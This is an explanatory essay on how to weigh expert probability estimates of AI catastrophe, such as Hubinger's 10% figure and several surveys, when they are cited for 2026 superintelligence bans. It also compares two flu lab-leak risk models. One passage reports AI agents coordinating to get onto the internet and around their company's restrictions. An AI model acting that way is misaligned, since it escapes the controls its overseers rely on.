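# How to judge expert forecasts of technology risk when they are used to justify restricting AI

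## How forecasts of catastrophe became arguments for restricting AI

In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, citing expert opinion, introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning, roughly, artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most intellectual work. Many specialists believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and some have estimated the probability. Campaigners and legislators cite the same warnings to support pauses, licensing and limits on data centres. Judging whether an estimate justifies such restrictions requires a method, because waiting to see whether it is right would be too dangerous, and because experts on new technologies have missed real harms as well as warned of ones that never came.

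### The estimate and the bill

The estimate that drew the most attention that month came after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping its models in line with what people intend, supported him. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes a post in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that the estimate was "not unreasonable". A writer in the magazine Prospect was dismayed that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, and that most coverage assumed the people building the technology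 must know best.

The complaint is fair, but a badly sourced number can still be close to the truth. A sceptic who dismisses it has in effect forecast a probability near zero, and should also explain where that estimate came from.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The act would permanently ban superintelligence, and would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version counts a system as advanced if its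 training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations, which outside estimates put at about the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems, and companies could not deploy unreleased ones. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced covers systems that exceed it across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. The change affects which forecasts apply to the bill, since AI that equals people at many tasks will presumably arrive sooner than AI that outperforms them in most domains, and an estimate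 of the danger from one does not carry over to the other.

The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the sponsors' press release, in which Casar said that "experts are warning" of a technology that could kill countless people, and Sanders said that scientists "have been clear" about the threat. Neither gave a probability, nor did the AI company employees who endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, came close when he called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported.

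The case for restricting AI has always rested on more than forecasts. The earlier announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, argued mainly from recent events. It cited, for example, an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. Investigators can examine an incident like that, but the claim that such incidents will lead to the end of humanity is still a forecast.

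### The open statements of 2023 and 2025

Public appeals to expert authority on this subject go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people signed early on, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. They warned of profound risks to society but gave no probability.

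Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The comparison with nuclear war conveys how bad the outcome would be, but the statement contains no numerical estimate of how likely it is and no proposal for a particular law.

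The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The statement again gave no numerical forecast, but it reverses the burden of proof, because once a ban is in place, developers have to supply a forecast of safety. A few months later, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, drew on the statement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to argue for an international moratorium. Hunt also cited warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

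All three documents relied on authority, offering a list of names and a shared judgement that the danger is serious. Numerical estimates came from individuals. By 2026 the warnings had appeared in draft legislation. The first finding in Sanders's draft of the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned" of catastrophic consequences. This finding accurately describes what experts have said, but it gives legislators no indication of how likely those consequences are.

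### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) a day later. Both bills went to committee, and neither has become law. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Sanders intends to reintroduce the legislation in the new Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants it at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. Democrats will then control the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump,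 who has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get round the human authorities. Because this definition depends on a system's effects, a regulator would have to forecast what a system could do to apply the ban before anyone has built it.

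More than 70 members of both Houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on Friday 13 November, but the Commons agenda for that day lists several other private members' bills first (UK Parliament, 2026, *What's on*), and the House seldom gets far down such a list. Without government support, the bill has little prospect of becoming law. Burnham is instead seeking an international agreement on AI safety through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20.

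The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7 to 0 for an ordinance banning superintelligence, which its author, Dave Rollo, justified as a response to "an existential risk". On 19 November the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced a veto. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she accepted that AI carries risks but objected that the city had no clear way to identify violations and that enforcement might require it to monitor private digital activity.

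### From a forecast to a restriction

Thomson could grant everything the experts said and still veto the ordinance, because a forecast is only one part of the case for a restriction. Written out, the case has three steps:

1. Without the restriction, the harm has probability *p*.
2. The restriction lowers that probability to some smaller value, *q*.
3. The reduction, *p* − *q*, is worth what the restriction costs.

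An expert's estimate of the danger bears on step 1. It leaves the other two where they were.

As an invented example, suppose an expert puts the risk, *p*, at 10%. A ban that every capable country obeys might reduce it to 2%. A ban in one country might leave it at 10% if the same work moves abroad, or raise it to 12% if the work moves to less careful developers. The expert's 10% is equally correct whether the restriction greatly reduces the risk, leaves it unchanged or increases it.

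Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a high *p* but rejects the ban. In 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). On 30 November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. He proposed slowing the work down instead, with outside testing and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar answered the same night that "we must ban" AI too powerful to control. The two men may not differ about *p* at all, since Amodei's objections to a ban concern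 steps 2 and 3. His company would lose a great deal under a ban, which is a good reason to examine those objections closely.

The sponsors do have an argument for the second step. Their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and Sanders cites the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev as proof that rivals can reach them. People who know about treaties and verification are better placed to judge whether arms control is a good guide to AI. A forecast of extinction supports the sponsors' argument only to the extent that it makes governments more willing to sign.

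Sanders has been unusually candid about the third step. In a Senate speech in December, he allowed that the experts' fears may turn out to be misplaced, but said Congress should act on them anyway. His argument is about the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. That threshold can be low if the potential loss is large enough. The argument may well be right, but it still requires an estimate of the probability of harm and a restriction that works.

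### The vocabulary

Public debate calls almost any statement about the future a prediction, which hides differences that change what the statement can support.

A *forecast* is an estimate of how likely an event is by a given date, allowing for everything the forecaster expects to happen, including new policies. A *projection* is a description of what would happen under certain assumptions, for instance that nobody takes any measures. If a family spends more than it earns, "At this rate the account will be empty by December" is a projection, and it can be sound even if the family cuts back and never runs out of money. "There is a 5% chance that the account will be empty by December" is a forecast, and the forecaster has already allowed for the family cutting back.

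Official warnings about AI are often closer to projections than forecasts. On 30 November Burnham read MPs a conclusion from the AI Security Institute, whose staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could outrun human oversight "on the current course". The last phrase states the assumption, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports no probability with it.

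The distinction also matters in step 1, where *p* is the risk without the restriction, because a forecast may already account for the chance that the restriction takes effect. Two experts might both forecast a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first expects no effective restriction and thinks one would make no difference. The second thinks an effective restriction is as likely as not, and puts the risk at 2% with it and 18% without it, which averages to 10%. A legislator who hears only "10%" cannot tell whether the expert thinks the restriction would remove 16 percentage points of risk or none.

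A *risk model* is an explicit chain of steps leading to harm, with a probability or a size for each step. Suppose a traveller is worried about being stranded overnight at a station. The first train is late 30% of the time, a late train makes the traveller miss the connection 50% of the time, and there is no later train on 20% of evenings. The chance of being stranded is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. Because each step is explicit, a friend who knows the timetable can dispute one estimate without disputing the whole model.

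A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate how often an event occurs. Someone planning a new kitchen, for example, might estimate how long it will take from how long their neighbours' kitchens took. Choosing which cases to use is especially hard for human extinction because no technology has yet caused it, so any comparison has to be with some other kind of event.

A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Superforecasters have shown good judgement about the near future, but tournament results cannot establish whether that judgement extends to unprecedented events decades away.

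### The order of work

Someone deciding how much weight to give an estimate should first establish which event it covers, by what date, and on what assumptions about policy, because two experts who seem to disagree may be answering different questions. They should then check whether the number rests on a risk model, a reference class or an overall impression.

No one would be left to check a forecast of extinction if it came true, but the people who make such forecasts also make shorter-range ones, and it is useful to look at their record on those. Coxon, for instance, told Newsnight that he expects a "large, large number" of hacking incidents next year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That forecast can be checked soon if someone first defines how many incidents count as a large number.

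Earlier cases come next, and they have to include both false alarms and missed warnings. A false alarm is a warning of serious harm that would not have occurred even without a restriction. A missed warning is a serious harm that experts failed to predict, or predicted to no effect.

The proposed measure should be considered last, because how good a forecast must be to justify it depends on what the measure does. A duty to report accidents can be justified by much weaker evidence than a permanent ban with prison sentences. People who start from the measure they want, or the one they fear, can usually find an expert whose estimate suits them.

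## Establishing exactly what was forecast

To check a quoted probability, a reader needs to know which event it covers, by what date, under what conditions (above all, what governments do in the meantime), who gave it, and what question they were answering. Reports tend to drop these details when they repeat a number from an earlier report. Several were missing from accounts of Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate within the month.

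### Hubinger's estimate

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". A longer extract in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* shows that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

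The event is therefore the death of every human being. A disaster that killed half the world's population would not count, and neither would a permanent loss of control that left people alive. The number is also a lower bound, so someone who believed 11% and someone who believed 60% could both have written the post.

"Within the next decade" most naturally means by September 2036, and Prospect reported it as covering the next decade. The Irish Times instead put the chance of AI obliterating humanity at more than 10% by the football World Cup in summer 2030. It seems to have combined Hubinger's probability with a date from Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" but gave no probability. The newspaper also credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", which fits Coxon better than Hubinger, who had not resigned.

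If the annual risk *r* is constant, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A 10% risk over the whole period makes this chance 0.9, so *r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*).

| Reading | Period | Annual risk | Risk by June 2030 | Risk by September 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next decade | 10 years | 1.0% | 4% | 10% |
| Before the World Cup | 3.75 years | 2.8% | 10% | 24% |

The misreading makes the annual risk about 2.7 times as high and changes which measures could help. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reported that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would arrive after the period given in the Irish Times had ended, but only halfway through Hubinger's.

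The arithmetic assumes a constant annual risk, but Hubinger probably does not, because he fears a kind of system that does not yet exist. His risk for the years to 2030 depends on when he expects superintelligence, which only he can say. That risk could be close to zero if he expects it in 2034, but if he expects it in 2028, most of his 10% could fall before the World Cup, and the Irish Times would be nearly right by coincidence.

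Hubinger stated no conditions on his forecast. He wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, but he gives no view in the post on what governments will do. His forecast is therefore most plainly read as already including whatever he expects from them. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, rounded the estimate to 10% and added the words "without proper safeguards". The added words turn the forecast into a projection that assumes proper safeguards are missing, and readers could conclude that Hubinger thinks such safeguards would remove the danger.

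The estimate also came from one person. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton's support on Newsnight added less than it seemed to. The presenter put the number to him, and according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, he answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it" before calling 10% not unreasonable, which he might also have said of 5% or 20%.

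Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presented Hubinger's view as one that leading figures have held for years, and listed estimates from Hinton (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (up to 20%) and Dario Amodei (25%). These numbers are similar but don't all refer to the same forecast. Hinton's range is for extinction with no ten-year limit, and Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which might leave most people alive.

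### What a change of wording does to a survey

In a survey, at least, everyone answers a written question. The best-known survey on this subject is now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, carried it out in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 was released. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

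| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

AI could cause extinction through a loss of control, but also in other ways, such as people using it to kill each other. The outcome in the bottom row therefore cannot be more likely than the one in the top row, yet its median is twice as high. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views to begin with, and the 2022 survey produced the same pair of medians. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding the 100-year limit did not change the median, so respondents either expected any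 catastrophe to come within a century or paid little attention to the limit.

The means are about two to three times as high as the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. A campaigner can therefore truthfully cite an average estimate of 16%, while an opponent cites the typical researcher's 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported versions of the claim that there was a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. They left out disempowerment, and the survey doesn't show how much of the 5% it accounts for.

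Wording can have far larger effects among people with less training. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events.

Even a carefully worded question can produce a misleading number if the report of the results rewords it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters called LEAP, described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each one closest to reality. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as a probability. But if every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of colleagues would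 choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though nobody thought the panel as a whole would choose it. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised the framing of the question, and according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute went back to the wording its panel had seen.

### Who answered, and who did not

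About 15% of the researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey responded, so the views of the other 85% are unknown. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had not bothered to open the survey. Katja Grace, who leads it, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and never mentioned risk, and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median among respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines was also 5%, so worried volunteers cannot have produced that number on their own.

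This is a good defence of the sample, but only about 10% of respondents described the social impact of such machines as a particular interest. The 5% may therefore be a fair estimate of what AI researchers would say if asked, but weak evidence of what they would say after a month's study.

An older survey shows how much a forecast can depend on who is asked. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups, taken in 2012 and 2013, on the chance of an existential catastrophe if machines reached a high level of intelligence. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, 65% replied, and their average answer was 24%. Among the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29% replied, with an average of 8%. Only a tenth of the Greek AI association's members replied, with an average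 of 6%. The overall average was 18%, but 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended the researchers' own conferences. Weighting the four groups equally would have given 14%.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed article in October 2025, but it reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the opinions in it are two years older than its publication date suggests.

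### "Human-level AI"

Many forecasts of catastrophe depend on when AI will reach some milestone, and the names of milestones are often vague. Suppose two people agree that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. One means software that does most office jobs as well as an ordinary employee. The other means machines that can also perform surgery and rewire a house, for less than a person would charge. If the office software arrives in 2032, only the first person will say the milestone has been reached.

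Surveys of experts have also used the same term for different achievements. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. Their respondents' median date for a 50% chance of it was 2040. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues used the same name for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and obtained 2047. The later group was forecasting a much harder achievement, so the later date does not by itself show that experts had grown more cautious over the decade. Müller and Bostrom later acknowledged that they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant.

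Even a precisely defined question can produce inconsistent forecasts. Grace and colleagues also asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should have been similar, but the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. The researchers could not explain the gap. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who named the year by which "every task" would reach a given probability implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

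A measurable test leaves less room for this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Anyone can look up whether it has happened. But the forecast covers only software, so a legislator worried about extinction needs a further argument connecting success at these tasks to that danger.

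### Risk with and without safeguards

Of the five items, the assumption about policy is the most harmful to leave out, because a forecast already accounts for the chance that governments will act.

If *s* is the expert's probability that a restriction takes effect, the forecast is an average of *p*, the risk without it, and *q*, the risk with it:

forecast = *s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

The forecast is unconditional, whereas *p* is conditional on there being no restriction. The two are equal only if the expert sees no chance of the restriction or thinks it would make no difference. Rearranging gives *p* = (forecast − *s* × *q*) / (1 − *s*). In the earlier example, an expert forecast 10%, thought the restriction would cut the risk to 2% and gave it an even chance of taking effect. Changing that chance changes the risk without it:

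| Chance that the restriction takes effect | Risk without it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 42% |

Quoting a forecast without its assumptions about safeguards can mislead in either direction. If an expert forecasts a 1% risk because they expect strict licensing within two years, that forecast is not evidence that licensing is unnecessary. A campaigner overstates the danger by presenting an estimate based on having no safeguards as a forecast, since some safeguards are likely.

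The condition may have a large effect on answers, but the available evidence cannot isolate that effect. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience the first AI Impacts question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention" (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Before the event, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. However, these people had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had progressed rapidly for more than two years since the researchers answered. To measure the effect of the instruction alone, someone would have to give it to a random half of the same audience.

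A conditional probability can be mistaken for an estimate of cause and effect. Suppose an expert believes that governments will pause AI only after a terrifying accident. Asked how likely a catastrophe is if governments pause, the expert pictures a world in which that accident has already happened, and gives a high number. This doesn't mean the expert thinks pauses are dangerous. Judging a pause requires a counterfactual estimate of how the risk would change if governments imposed one now, with everything else as it is.

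### The checklist applied to one figure

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from "dangerous capabilities", which include deception, weapons design and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. This figure is twice Hubinger's minimum, so the forecast sounds worse than his.

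1. *What is the event?* A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation. A purely financial disaster would qualify, so the figure is compatible with a negligible risk of extinction. Lower thresholds produce higher numbers still. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

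2. *By what date?* September 2030, five years after the first round of questions.

3. *On what conditions?* The 21.5% assumes business as usual, with no additional safeguards specific to AI. With "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, it falls to 12%. These are estimates of *p* and *q*, which few surveys provide, but the description of the mitigations was deliberately brief and experts may have imagined different policies. Nobody can credit the difference to a particular bill.

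4. *Who answered?* Specialists in AI risk, each of whom rated only the risks they knew about. The researchers could track 826 invitations, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants came through professional networks or put themselves forward on a public form. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and that these ones have no record of accurate forecasting. They chose specialists because generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to compare 24 technical subjects.

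5. *How did the question run?* Participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. This format may tempt people to put a few points on every level, which would help to explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The published figure is a mean, so a few very high answers can raise it.

In autumn 2025, a partly self-selected panel of AI-risk specialists gave an average probability of 21.5% that, if nobody added safeguards, dangerous AI capabilities would cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage by September 2030. If governments add safeguards before then, that condition will not hold, and the outcome will not show whether the panel was right.

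## Examining what the estimate rests on

Hubinger offered his figure of more than 10% as a personal view, without a calculation. Even when readers know what such a number covers, how far they should believe it depends on how the forecaster reached it.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does with crashes among similar drivers. The second is to reason from a theory that both sides trust. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is searching six plaster busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and Holmes can put the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds without having met such a thief before. The third, for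 a forecaster who can do neither, is to rely on personal judgement, perhaps citing a good record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that no estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rests on past cases or a trusted theory. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison depends on shaky assumptions and does not address control. The estimates therefore rest on judgement alone. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer and no quantitative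 models.

They conclude that governments should not act on these numbers, partly for a political reason. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and it cannot explain a forecaster's hunch. This objection applies even if the hunch turns out to be right.

Judgement can also err in a predictable direction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, doesn't want to sound overconfident and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. People who expect the future to resemble the present tend to err the other way and underrate disasters they have never seen.

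Among extinction risks, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits, so they can extrapolate to impacts far larger than any on record. But as titotal points out, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. The well-founded estimate therefore covers only the case where nobody intervenes. A forecast of extinction by asteroid would also need a judgement about human behaviour, as a forecast about AI does.

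Having a lot of data does not guarantee a good estimate either. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extends the curve to a death toll equal to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause human extinction in the next 50 years, an estimate titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The curve fits attacks over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it by a further factor of ten million. If the curve bends slightly downwards, the true probability could be 1,000 times lower.

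Most estimates therefore mix past cases, theory and judgement in different proportions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that, for reference classes, the difference between AI and other subjects is a matter of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so by 2015, but the event could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. A practical test is how far the estimate moves when someone chooses a different but reasonable class. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that it might move by 20% for car insurance. For AI, it can move from one end of the scale to the other. No past technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a probability near zero, but many species have died out after meeting a more capable competitor, which suggests a high one.

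Defenders of forecasting also reply that people who decline to give a number still make a judgement without stating it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, supports this reply. Nobody has past cases or a theory of alien invasions, so governments must be judging that the chance is tiny. A government that leaves AI alone because no estimate is good enough is likewise acting as if the risk were below its threshold for action. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that in a free society, whoever wants a restriction has to justify it. That is a respectable rule for deciding under ignorance, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

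Their argument does establish that Hubinger's 10% is no measurement, and that nobody should treat the difference between 10% and 5% as information.

### Two flu models, 40 million times apart

A risk model gives a sceptic more to examine, as the dispute over altered flu viruses shows. Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* that in 2012 two teams published experiments that had made H5N1, a deadly bird flu, able to spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the best animal substitute for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 might evolve naturally to cause a pandemic, but critics feared that the altered virus would escape from a laboratory and start one.

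Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance of that in two steps:

1. *A worker catches the virus.* US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. Four divided by 2,044 is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
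2. *The infection spreads worldwide.* Estimates from simulations and simpler models ranged from 5% to 60%.

Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year, and Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded the upper figure to 0.1%. They also used data from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

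For the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The article gave the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and the expected toll as at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year. These figures are inconsistent, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200. The 2 million was wrong, because a pandemic that infected 24% of 7 billion people and killed 1% of them would cause about 17 million deaths. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) changed the range to between 20 million and 1.6 billion, so the expected toll of 2,000 was right. Other articles have repeated the uncorrected range, and a reader who checks their multiplication could wrongly conclude that the risk is a tenth of what Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated.

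Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US accident reports and adjusted both steps for conditions in his own laboratory. He concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years. The table lists his adjustments and the factor by which each lowers the risk per laboratory-year.

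| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by worker, for a laboratory of 10 people | 3.4 | US laboratories averaged 34 people with access |
| Replaces four infections with fewer than one | 4 | None of the four involved a virus |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
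| Antiviral drug prevents infection | 5 | 80% efficacy if given early |
| Vaccine and drug reduce the virus a worker sheds | 100 | His assumption, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one | 100 | Erasmus policy |
| Virus has adapted to ferrets rather than people | 2 | His assumption |

The first five adjustments reduce the chance of an infection about 2,000-fold, to one in a million per laboratory-year. The other three reduce the chance of spread 20,000-fold, to at most 3 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year, or once in 33 billion years. This is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

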